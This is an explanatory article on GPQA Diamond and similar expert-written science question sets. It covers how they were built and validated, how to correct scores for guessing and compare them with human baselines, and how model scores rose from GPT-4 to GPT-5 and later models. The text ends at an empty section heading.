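# AI model scores on expert-written graduate-level question sets, 2023 to 2026

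## What an expert question set measures and how to read a score

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that AI developers and outside evaluators use to test language models on science. It is the hardest part of GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and seven co-authors released in November 2023. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right, and early models did not do much better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scores 30.56% on the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models. GPT-4 scored 39% when the set came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

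By late 2026, the best models answered nearly every question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* in October 2026 with 96.3%. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself instead of relying on developers' figures. On November 19, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 96.5% on *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many model providers. The 0.2-point gap is less than half a question on a 198-question test, and the two companies ran the test differently, so the gap is very weak evidence of which model is better.

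An expert question set is a fixed list of specialist questions, written by people trained in the field, that have short, checkable answers. GPQA is one such set. The other with a comparable following is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which was first released in January 2025 and has 2,500 questions across more than a hundred subjects. Both sets have an answer key fixed in advance, and a model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the key. Models get no partial credit, and their reasoning isn't graded.

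### A sample question

One question that Vals AI prints concerns a quantum system with two energy states, one lasting about a billionth of a second (10⁻⁹ s) and the other ten times as long. The test-taker must choose how far apart the two energies need to be for an observer to tell them apart clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy that physicists use for atoms).

The energy of a short-lived state is spread over a width of roughly ħ/τ, where τ is the lifetime and ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV·s. The width is 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the longer-lived one. Two levels closer together than these widths can't be clearly distinguished. Three of the four options are smaller than 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV, so the answer is 10⁻⁴ eV.

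Someone who remembers how lifetime relates to width can answer this question with one line of arithmetic. Anyone else has to work out from the wording what to look up, and GPQA was designed to create that obstacle. A question is search-resistant if a skilled person from outside the specialism cannot answer it by searching the web. In another, clearer example from Vals AI, a chemist leaves the lab complaining that her compounds are "on top of each other", and the question is what she most likely means. According to the answer key, the compounds have similar polarities. In chromatography, a standard way of separating a mixture, such compounds travel about the same distance, so their spots overlap. Searching for her complaint is unlikely to help anyone who does not already know that she is talking about chromatography.

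GPQA tested whether people could answer its questions by searching the web. Highly skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access got 34% right, spending more than 30 minutes on each question on average. People who held or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field got 65%.

Artificial Analysis prints those two human scores next to its Diamond scores, but they are not directly comparable. The human scores come from the wider pool of GPQA questions, while Diamond keeps only questions that the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. The experts' 65% therefore includes failures on questions that are not in Diamond, so the best model's 96.3% does not show that it beats the experts by 31 points.

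### Correcting for guessing

On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right. This floor is the chance level, and it makes low scores look better than they are. The usual correction starts from a simple picture. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share c of the questions and picks blindly on the rest. If g is the chance level, its expected score s is

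s = c + (1 − c)g

because it gets all of the questions it knows and a fraction g of those it does not. Solving for c gives

c = (s − g)/(1 − g)

For GPT-4's 39%, c = (0.39 − 0.25)/0.75, which is 18.7%. For GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, c = 0.713/0.75, or 95.1%.

| Who answered | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, as run by Vals AI | 30.6% | 7.4% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access (wider GPQA set) | 34% | 12.0% |
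| GPT-4, at the set's release | 39% | 18.7% |
| Experts in the field (wider GPQA set) | 65% | 53.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, as run by Artificial Analysis | 96.3% | 95.1% |

The correction subtracts a third of the percentage of questions the model got wrong, so it affects low scores much more than high ones. It lowers a score of 39% by 20 points, to about 19%, and a score of 96.3% by just over one point. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra is 57 points in raw scores and 76 points after the correction.

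The formula assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses at random among the four options. A model that could always rule out two options and guessed between the other two would score about 50%, and the formula would imply that it knew a third of the answers when it knew none of them outright. The formula can also underestimate what a model knows. Question writers try to make the wrong options plausible, and a model that falls for them does worse on those questions than random guessing would, so the formula understates what it knows on the other questions.

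The formula also assumes that every question gets a readable answer. The research institute Epoch AI, which runs GPQA Diamond itself, counts an answer only if the model gives it in the required form, the word "Answer" followed by a letter. Under that rule, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs and open-mistral-7b got 13%. The formula turns 15% into −13%, although knowledge can't be negative. Epoch AI attributes these scores to poor formatting. That sort of problem is usually the first explanation to consider for a score below chance, because a model would need some information about the right answers to avoid them consistently.

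The score expected from random guessing also differs between question sets. Only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options each, and the rest require an exact answer that a guess is unlikely to match. Random guessing on HLE therefore earns at most about 5%. A score of 25%, which is chance level on GPQA Diamond, reflects a fair amount of knowledge on HLE.

### From school tests to expert questions

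Models have saturated GPQA's predecessor, MMLU. In 2020 the standard tests of language models covered linguistic skill and common sense, and the top models had reached human level on GLUE (2018) and its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) within about a year of each test's release. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to test school and professional subjects instead. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The team chose multiple choice because free-form text is notoriously hard to grade and had no standard metric.

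The test was hard at first. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about chance, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where they had it and educated guesses otherwise. They expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

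MMLU remained difficult for a few years. The model Chinchilla scored 67.6% on it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) later reported, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, that the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, and gave this as a reason for building a harder test, HLE.

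A test no longer tells strong models apart once they all score above 90%. The ceiling is the highest expected score for a model with perfect knowledge. It is below 100% if the answer key contains errors, because some correct answers are then marked wrong. Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. Saturation occurs when the best models score so close to the ceiling that the set no longer separates them. As an invented example, if four of Diamond's 198 keys were wrong, a perfect model would get 194 questions right, or 98.0%, and Gemini 4 Argon's score of 96.5% would leave about three questions of headroom.

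*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI site, uses a looser test, calling a benchmark saturated when the most capable models get near-perfect results. By either standard, GPQA Diamond is now saturated, as MMLU is. Vals AI, which has stopped running it on new models, lists 26 models above 90%. Its scores don't help someone choose between Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which tie at 93.43% although Fable's listed price is more than six times as high.

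Developers seem to have drawn the same conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, names nine benchmarks from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model that scored 96.3%, and GPQA is not among them. OpenRouter still runs GPQA to check that the servers behind a model are working, reasoning that if a model that normally answers these questions correctly suddenly fails them, something in the deployment has probably broken.

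Expert-written questions were a way to give scores room to rise again, and they also changed what the test measured. MMLU deliberately drew on material that anyone could find online, because it was meant to measure what a model had learned from its training text, most of which came from the internet. With a search-resistant question, finding the right page should not be enough, so a correct answer is better evidence that the model can apply what it has read. That evidence is still imperfect, because once a set is public, its questions can end up in later models' training data, which evaluators call contamination. OpenRouter concedes that nobody who runs a public benchmark can rule this out.

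### What the format leaves out

Grading by answer key only works for certain questions. HLE's rules for contributors required each question to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and "non-searchable", with an answer short enough for automatic checking, and barred open-ended questions and matters of interpretation. GPQA restricts answers further, to a choice of four options. These formats leave out much of what specialists know, such as how to judge which of two research projects is worth a year's work, or whether a colleague's odd result is a discovery or the effect of contamination.

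Multiple-choice questions always include the right answer, so a model can test each option against the question, which is often easier than producing an answer itself. HLE mixes both kinds of question, and its organisers found that models did better on the multiple-choice ones, though luck accounts for part of the difference. You also can't tell from a correct choice how the model reached it. When a model got a question right through faulty reasoning, HLE's organisers encouraged contributors to rework it, for instance by adding options.

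GPQA also does not test the work scientists do outside exams. Each question supplies all the data, so the model does not have to decide what to measure, run an experiment, notice that the apparatus has drifted or start again the next week. The questions are independent, so an error in one does not affect the next, whereas an early mistake in a long project can spoil months of work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic recipe for a reasoning test as text-only questions that are easy to grade and that an expert can answer within several hours. It calls this recipe obsolete and GPQA the emblematic case.

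"Humanity's Last Exam" states that high accuracy on HLE would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions but would not alone suggest that a model can do research on its own. OpenRouter calls GPQA a narrow evaluation and advises reading its scores alongside tests of coding, factuality and instruction-following.

The format's narrowness also made it popular. A fixed list of questions with an answer key costs little to run. By OpenRouter's figures, Gemini 4 Argon costs about ten cents a question, or roughly $19 for one pass through all 198. Anyone can repeat the run on a new model, and no panel of judges has to agree on what counts as a good answer. Epoch AI's proposed replacements, which each drop some part of this format, take more time and money to build.

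## 2023: how GPQA was built and checked

GPQA is cheap to run, but David Rein's team at New York University spent about $120,000 creating it, not counting Rein's own salary, and paid its experts almost $100 an hour on average. The team wanted test material for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so the questions had to be hard for non-specialists to answer even with a web search. Non-specialists also fail questions that are badly worded or have the wrong answer key, so the team had to check both that other specialists reached the same answer as the writer and that non-specialists did not.

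### Six people for every question

A specialist in biology, physics or chemistry wrote a question in their own field, with four answer options. Another specialist in the same field, the first expert validator, answered it and commented on it. The writer revised the question once, using those comments, and a second expert validator answered the revised version. Finally, three non-expert validators, skilled people from outside the field, tried to answer it with unrestricted web access.

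Expert validators tested whether each question had an objective answer. If a specialist who had no part in writing the question picks the same option as the writer, the answer is probably more than the writer's opinion. A mismatch could mean that the question is faulty or that the validator made a mistake, so Rein's team read all the expert validators' responses by hand to find out which. In a quarter of the mismatches, the validator explicitly described their own mistake.

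One question about quantum computing shows how the steps worked. Solvers had to choose the correct expression for a quantum state after noise had acted on it, using Kraus operators, which are matrices that describe a noisy process. The first validator admitted making a careless mistake and explained that a solver's first impulse is to calculate, although it is enough to check which options satisfy two general conditions. The second validator noticed that the question referred to the Kraus operators of a state, when only processes have them. The writer's single round of revision was already over, so the wording stayed the same.

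### What the money paid for

Rein's team gives a rough breakdown of the time each question took. The table adds the cost of each step at $100 an hour.

| Step | People | Minutes each | Total minutes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 1 | 30 | 30 | $50 |
| Expert validation | 2 | 15 | 30 | $50 |
| Non-expert validation | 3 | 20 | 60 | $100 |
| Whole question | 6 | | 120 | $200 |

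At $200 a question, $120,000 pays for about 600 questions, including those the team later filtered out. This estimate is rough because the times are rounded and match the real ones only on average.

Half of the money went to non-experts, who mostly got the questions wrong, which is evidence that the questions are hard to answer by searching. They spent over 35 minutes per question on average, longer than the breakdown allows. Some were interested in the questions, and the team offered large bonuses for correct answers. The bonuses make the result more convincing, because low scores from people with no reason to try would be weak evidence that the questions are hard.

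Expert validation was the least thorough part of the process. Fifteen minutes is a short time to check a question that took another specialist half an hour to write, and some of the experts' wrong answers may come from haste. Doubling the time for both expert validators would have added about $50 a question, or $30,000 over 600 questions. Rein's team thought that giving experts much more time at every step could raise the cost of a set like this to the high six or even seven figures, or force its makers to settle for fewer questions. More money also wouldn't solve recruitment, because people with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and don't need extra income. A project like GPQA therefore depends on their interest in testing AI.

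### Extended, main and Diamond

The questions form three nested sets. The extended set contains every question the team collected. The main set contains 448 of them, and the Diamond set contains 198 of those.

A question has to pass two tests to get into Diamond:

- Both expert validators answered it correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
- No more than one of the three non-expert validators answered it correctly.

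Short descriptions of Diamond usually leave out the exception in the first test. Vals AI describes Diamond as the questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as the questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered incorrectly, which is the same threshold for non-experts. Because of the exception, Diamond includes some questions that one of the two experts got wrong. The exception makes sense if the aim is to find questions with a sound answer key, because a validator who can point to their own arithmetic slip has not cast doubt on the key.

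Three attempts are too few to establish that any particular question is search-resistant. Suppose that each non-expert has a 60% chance of finding the answer to some question on the web. The chance that at most one of the three succeeds is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.35

so about a third of such questions would still pass the second test. The evidence is much stronger for the set as a whole, because it rests on hundreds of attempts. Expert agreement has a similar limit: two people can reach the same wrong answer, or the right one for a bad reason, so it is good evidence for a key but not proof.

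### How people scored

The expert validators answered 65% of the extended set correctly. They worked on questions in their own field, without preparation, and within the time the team paid for.

The validators disagreed with the writer on 35% of answers, and described their own mistake in a quarter of those cases. Counting those cases as agreement adds about 9 points (0.25 × 35) to the 65%, which gives 74%. This figure estimates how often an expert ends up accepting the writer's answer, so it is useful for judging the questions. It is too high as a human test score, because a model that picks the wrong option can't earn the point by admitting its mistake afterward.

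The 74% discounts mistakes that the experts identified in their own answers, which is evidence in favour of the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* instead describes it as the experts' accuracy after discounting questions that they found to be flawed. If removing flawed questions had raised the score from 65% to 74%, about 12% of the questions would have been flawed by the experts' own account (65/0.74 is 88, the percentage of questions left).

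The non-experts scored 34%, nine points above blind guessing, so web access evidently helped them, but they still scored far below the experts.

It is less clear which GPQA set GPT-4's release score of 39% comes from. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* lists it under Diamond. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) gives the same number for "GPQA" without naming a subset. A scientist's blog post, *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), reports 36% for GPT-4 from Epoch AI's runs on Diamond, with a typical standard error of around two points. A score of 39% would therefore not be surprising on Diamond, but it could also come from another set. This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with people in 2023, when GPT-4 scored far below the experts and only slightly above the non-experts.

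| Score | Who | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Expert validators | Extended set |
| 74% | Expert validators, counting admitted mistakes as agreement | Extended set |
| 34% | Non-expert validators with web access | A wider set than Diamond |
| 39% | GPT-4 at the set's release | Unclear |

### Why 65% is not a score on Diamond

Artificial Analysis prints the 65% and 34% beside its Diamond scores and presents them as results on the 198 Diamond questions. Under the admission rule, neither number can be right for those questions.

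At most one of the three non-experts got each Diamond question right, so their average score on Diamond cannot exceed one third, or 33.3%. A score of 34% is therefore too high. Any question that all three got wrong lowers the average further, and Diamond almost certainly contains some.

For the experts, let m be the share of Diamond questions on which one of the two validators made an admitted mistake. They got everything else right, so their combined score on Diamond is

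1 − m/2

For this to equal 65%, m would have to be 70%, or about 139 questions with an admitted mistake. But only about 9% of expert answers were admitted mistakes. The 600 questions produced 1,200 expert answers, so if that rate holds for both validators, there were roughly 105 admitted mistakes. That is fewer than 139, even if all of them were on Diamond questions.

The mix-up makes models look better against people than the evidence supports, because a model that scores 70% on Diamond appears to have outscored the experts. A like-for-like comparison would run the model on the whole extended set, including the ambiguous questions and those with wrong answer keys, many of which the team removed when it built Diamond.

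### Why the validators' own score doesn't help

The validators' accuracy on the 198 Diamond questions can't serve as the baseline, because their answers decided which questions were included. If the selection rule had no exception for admitted mistakes, they would have scored 100% on Diamond regardless of their ability.

A score is needed from a third expert who had no part in selecting the questions. How far that score would be from 65% depends on why experts get questions wrong.

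In a hypothetical question set, any given expert has a 90% chance of answering each question in the easier half correctly and a 40% chance for each question in the harder half. Experts average 65%, the same as on GPQA. If only the questions that two experts both answered correctly are kept, about 81% (0.9²) of the easier questions and 16% (0.4²) of the harder ones remain. About 84% of the remaining questions are therefore from the easier half, and a third expert would score about 82% on them, compared with 100% for the two experts used to select them.

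If p is the chance that an expert answers a given question correctly, a third expert's expected score on the surviving questions is the average of p³ divided by the average of p², both taken over the original set. If p were 65% for every question, because experts made random slips or had different gaps in their knowledge, the third expert would also score 65%. If instead p were 100% for some questions and zero for the rest, because the answer keys for the rest were wrong and no expert would choose the answers in them, the third expert would score 100%.

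The GPQA data leave a wide range between these two cases. The filter on non-experts adds to the uncertainty because it removes questions that outsiders can answer. Those questions are probably easier for experts too, so the filter should lower the third expert's score by an unknown amount. A clean baseline for Diamond requires new experts to answer the questions.

### The experts OpenAI recruited

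When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, it recruited experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 was the first model to surpass them. The experts scored just under 70% and o1 scored 78%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, which reposts part of a Nature article.

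This is probably the origin of the 69.7% that many people quote as the human score on GPQA. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* notes that the number doesn't appear in the GPQA preprint. It matches 138 correct answers out of 198, so it may come from a single attempt at each question, although about one in five percentages with one decimal place would match some whole number of questions by chance. If so, the standard error is about 3.3 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 63% to 76%. By that estimate, o1's lead over the human score was real but not large.

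The 69.7% expert score is a better comparison for Diamond scores than 65%, because the experts answered the same questions as the models and had no part in choosing them. But OpenAI didn't report in its announcement how many experts took part, how much time they had, whether they could search the web, or whether they answered only questions in their own field. Each could change the score by several points.

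The last of them could matter most. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* assumes that the experts answered questions in all three sciences, and argues that beating them would then be unimpressive, just as a coding model isn't superhuman merely for answering questions about one programming language better than a specialist in another. The post then estimates how well a scientist does outside their own field, assuming that each expert got every question in their own subject right and that each subject makes up a third of the set. Then 33.3 of the experts' 69.7 points come from their own subject, and the remaining 36.4 come from the other two thirds of the set, which is a score of about 55% on those questions.

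Diamond's 198 questions are split into 19 in biology, 93 in chemistry and 86 in physics, rather than equal thirds. These counts can be worked out from the scores by subject that OpenAI published for o1 and two other models, using the scores obtained by taking the most common of 64 answers. In biology, for example, the scores are 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4%, which are 12, 14 and 13 out of 19. If experts got every question in their own field right, as the post assumes, a chemist would need to get only 43% of the other questions right to reach 69.7% overall, while a biologist would need 66%. The 55% figure is therefore poorly supported, even if the experts did answer questions outside their fields, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

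If the experts answered only questions in their own subjects, 69.7% is surprisingly low. Diamond consists of questions that specialists had mostly answered correctly, and the invented example above gave 82% for a new expert on questions chosen that way. Specialists may often fail for reasons that have little to do with the question, such as working in a neighbouring subfield or making a slip, as GPQA's validators admitted to doing. Or OpenAI's recruits may have had less time or less reason to try hard. The published information isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

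OpenAI cautioned that the result did not imply that o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. OpenAI was less precise in December 2025, when it wrote that GPT-4's 39% was below "the expert baseline of 70%" when GPQA came out, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. The expert score available in November 2023 was 65%, on the extended set. The 70% matches the test that OpenAI ran ten months later.

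*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* also gives a more general reason not to read Diamond as a test of superhuman ability. Three experts, one from each science, could be expected to score 100% together, leaving a model no room to do better. That is right about people collectively, because GPQA's answer key contains only answers that some specialist already knew. A model can still outscore any individual, and it can cover all three sciences, which few people can do.

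By the GPQA team's own figures, a properly documented baseline for all 198 questions would cost only about $5,000, with one new specialist per question working for 15 minutes at $100 an hour. Giving each specialist a full hour would raise the cost to about $20,000.

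## 2024 to August 2025: GPQA Diamond scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. By August 2025, GPT-5 was answering about 85% of the questions correctly. The table lists the models that led or came close to leading in between. Vals AI tested most of them in one setup but has no result for GPT-4, so the table also includes Epoch AI's scores and, where available, the developer's own.

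| Came out | Model | Vals AI | Epoch AI | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | – | 33% | – |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | – | 43% | 42.5% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | – | 48% | 50.4% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.3% | 49% | 49.9% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.3% | 56% | 59.4% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | – | 70% | 73.3% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 73.2% | 76% | 75.7% |
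| April 2025 | o3 | 84.1% | – | 82.8% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 88.1% | 87% | 87.5% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.7% |

In the Epoch AI column, the scores for models up to o1-preview come from Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, and the o1 score comes from *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time*. Most of the developers' figures come from OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of testing code that also lists the scores Anthropic reported for Claude. Epoch AI tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Vals AI tested the "latest" Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is probably the October 2024 update, for which Epoch AI got 58%.

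Epoch AI compared eight published scores with its own runs and found no significant difference for any of them. Seven of the eight came from the models' developers, and on average they were 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's. The remaining gaps between columns come from sampling noise and differences in test setup.

### Larger and better-trained models, to mid-2024

In Epoch AI's runs, the best score rose from 33% for the June 2023 GPT-4 to 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year later. Corrected for guessing, the score rose from 11% to 41%.

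Some of this came from scale. Epoch AI estimates training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, used about 8 × 10²³ operations and scored 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Llama 3-70B used ten times as many and scored 38%. Llama 3.1-405B used about five times as many again and scored 51%.

Each of these models also had newer data and training methods, so compute doesn't explain all of the improvement. Llama 3.1-70B scored 45%, seven points higher than Llama 3-70B, which came out three months earlier and used the same estimated compute. That gap is about one and a half standard errors, so it's only weak evidence of better training. Anthropic's models provide stronger evidence. Epoch AI scored Claude 3 Sonnet at 39% and Claude 3 Opus, the largest of that family, at 48%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored eight points higher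 than Opus, even though it ran faster and cost less, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum*.

Developers had begun to use GPQA in their advertising by then. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* claimed state-of-the-art GPQA results for Opus. InfoQ's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3 Models, Highlighting Opus and Its Near-Human Capabilities* (2024) reported Anthropic's comparison, in which Opus scored 50.4% and GPT-4 scored 35.7%.

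### Reasoning models, from September 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, meaning one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning for that training. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6%, o1-preview 73.3% and the full o1 77.3%, with each attempt scored separately (pass@1). OpenAI's best released model gained about 23 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1-preview, as much as the whole field had gained in a year.

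Scores kept rising after o1, but by less each time. In Vals AI's runs, o1 got 27% of the questions wrong, o3 got 16% wrong and GPT-5 got 14% wrong. When GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5*, 2025), it scored lower with both outside testers than Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. OpenAI reported 88.4% without tools for GPT-5 pro, a version with more reasoning time.

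Models without extended reasoning kept improving after mid-2024, alongside the reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 69.5% in February 2025, and GPT-4.1, a cheaper model, scored 66.3% in April. Either would have led the field by a wide margin a year earlier. Some of their gain may come from training on text that reasoning models wrote, but OpenAI hasn't said. The rise of reasoning models also matches the acceleration in progress only loosely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in an index of many tests to April 2024, five months before o1, and says only that it "roughly coincides" with their rise.

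### The first claim to beat PhD-level experts

The o1 announcement was also the first in which a developer claimed that its model outperformed PhD-level experts on GPQA. OpenAI compared o1 with PhDs it had recruited, who scored just under 70%, but gave few details about how it tested them. There are also reasons for caution about the model's score.

OpenAI released only o1-preview that day, and o1 followed in December. Epoch AI measured o1-preview at 70%, level with the experts, and o1 at 76%. The o1 score supports the claim, though the model's lead over the experts is only about six points.

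The widely quoted 78% is also not a single-attempt score but matches OpenAI's result for majority voting, which submits the most common of 64 answers. The 93% in physics that Human Progress quotes next to it matches the single-attempt score of 92.8%, not the voted score of 94.2%. Voting added only 0.7 points to o1's overall score but five points to o1-preview's.

The lead comes entirely from the physics questions. OpenAI published single-attempt scores by subject, and *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) confirms the number of questions in each subject.

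| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Share of GPT-4o's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |

If o1 had matched GPT-4o in physics and kept its gains elsewhere, it would have scored about 63% overall, below the experts. Its chemistry score of 64.7% is lower than the experts' overall score, but OpenAI didn't publish the experts' results by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether o1 beat chemists at chemistry. The biology row is nearly useless as a measure of progress, because a gain of 7.6 points on 19 questions is between one and two questions.

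### How training on chains of thought could raise scores

OpenAI hasn't published its algorithm for o1, but the general method is well known. A model writes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the standard way to improve mathematical reasoning. The feedback is only whether an answer was right, so the model learns very little chemistry or physics from it. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one fails.

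A sample question in Vals AI's prompt shows why that could be enough. It asks for the energy of the third excited state of a particle in a three-dimensional harmonic potential (one whose force grows in proportion to distance), and how many independent states share that energy. The energy levels are (n + 3/2)ħω, where ω is the oscillation frequency, and (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 states share level n. The lowest state is n = 0, so the third excited state is n = 3, with energy (9/2)ħω and 10 states. One of the wrong options has the right energy but only 3 states. A model may have both formulas stored and still pick that option if it answers too quickly.

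Small improvements in accuracy at each step add up over a long solution, even if the model learns no new facts. If a question takes five steps and a model gets each one right 85% of the time, it finishes correctly 44% of the time (0.85⁵). At 95% a step, it finishes correctly 77% of the time.

The subject scores fit this account, since o1 gained most in physics, where questions tend to need calculation. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that models answer from memory, also fit it.

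| Model | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49.9% | 39.0% |
| o1 | 75.7% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4.5 (no extended reasoning) | 69.5% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 81.3% | 19.3% |

From GPT-4o to o1, the GPQA score rose by 26 points and the SimpleQA score by less than four. The small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini answer far fewer of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly than GPT-4.5, yet they beat it on GPQA by 8 and 12 points. SimpleQA doesn't test graduate science, so o4-mini could recall textbook chemistry well despite its low score on trivia. Even so, these results are hard to explain if GPQA scores depend mostly on how much a model has memorised.

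Reasoning may also help a model recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and found that reasoning helped even on simple factual questions with nothing to work out. To find the cause, the team replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one test, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless, though it didn't account for the whole gain. Most of the gain came back when the team gave the model the related facts from the real reasoning and left reasoning off. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to recall. However, wrong facts in the reasoning made wrong answers more likely.

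These experiments didn't use GPQA, whose questions mix recall with calculation. Another study of factual recall, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), found that models did 6.9% worse on average when forced to skip their thinking. Adding an instruction to think step by step improved results by only 0.8%. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompting for a chain of thought didn't consistently raise GPQA scores. That suggests models need training to benefit from long reasoning.

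### The same models with thinking on and off

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the other differences between the two models. Several developers sell models that can run with or without extended thinking, and Vals AI tested some of them both ways. A few of these came out after GPT-5 and are included here only for this comparison.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
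|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.4% | 75.0% | +5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70.0% | 76.3% | +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | +6.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 80.3% | +4.0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 85.4% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 81.6% | 76.5% | −5.1 |

Thinking raised the scores of the four Claude models by about 6.5 points on average, or 13 questions. Four gains of similar size are probably not luck, though any one of them could partly be. Results for the other models are much less consistent. Grok 4 Fast gained 23 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with thinking on, which is odd enough that the row could be mislabelled. Vals AI offers no explanation.

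Turning thinking on raises Claude's score by six points, much less than the 23-point gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview. The six points may understate the effect of reasoning training. Vals AI's prompt asks every model to reason step by step, so a model with thinking off still writes out some reasoning before it answers, and the comparison is between short and long reasoning. Training one model to run in both modes may also improve its short answers.

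Claude's scores are consistent with that. In Vals AI's runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% without thinking and 75.3% with it. Half of the 16-point gain from 3.5 to 3.7 was therefore present without thinking. Only Anthropic could say whether that half came from reasoning training, better data or a larger model.

OpenAI's effort settings allow a finer comparison because they change how long a single model thinks. From low to high effort, o3-mini went from 67.6% to 77.2% on GPQA, o4-mini from 73.6% to 81.3% and o3 from 78.6% to 83.4%. None of their SimpleQA scores changed by more than a point. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues found on one test that adding meaningless filler text stopped improving factual recall after about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Some thinking seems to be enough to recall a fact, while more thinking continues to improve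 GPQA scores.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

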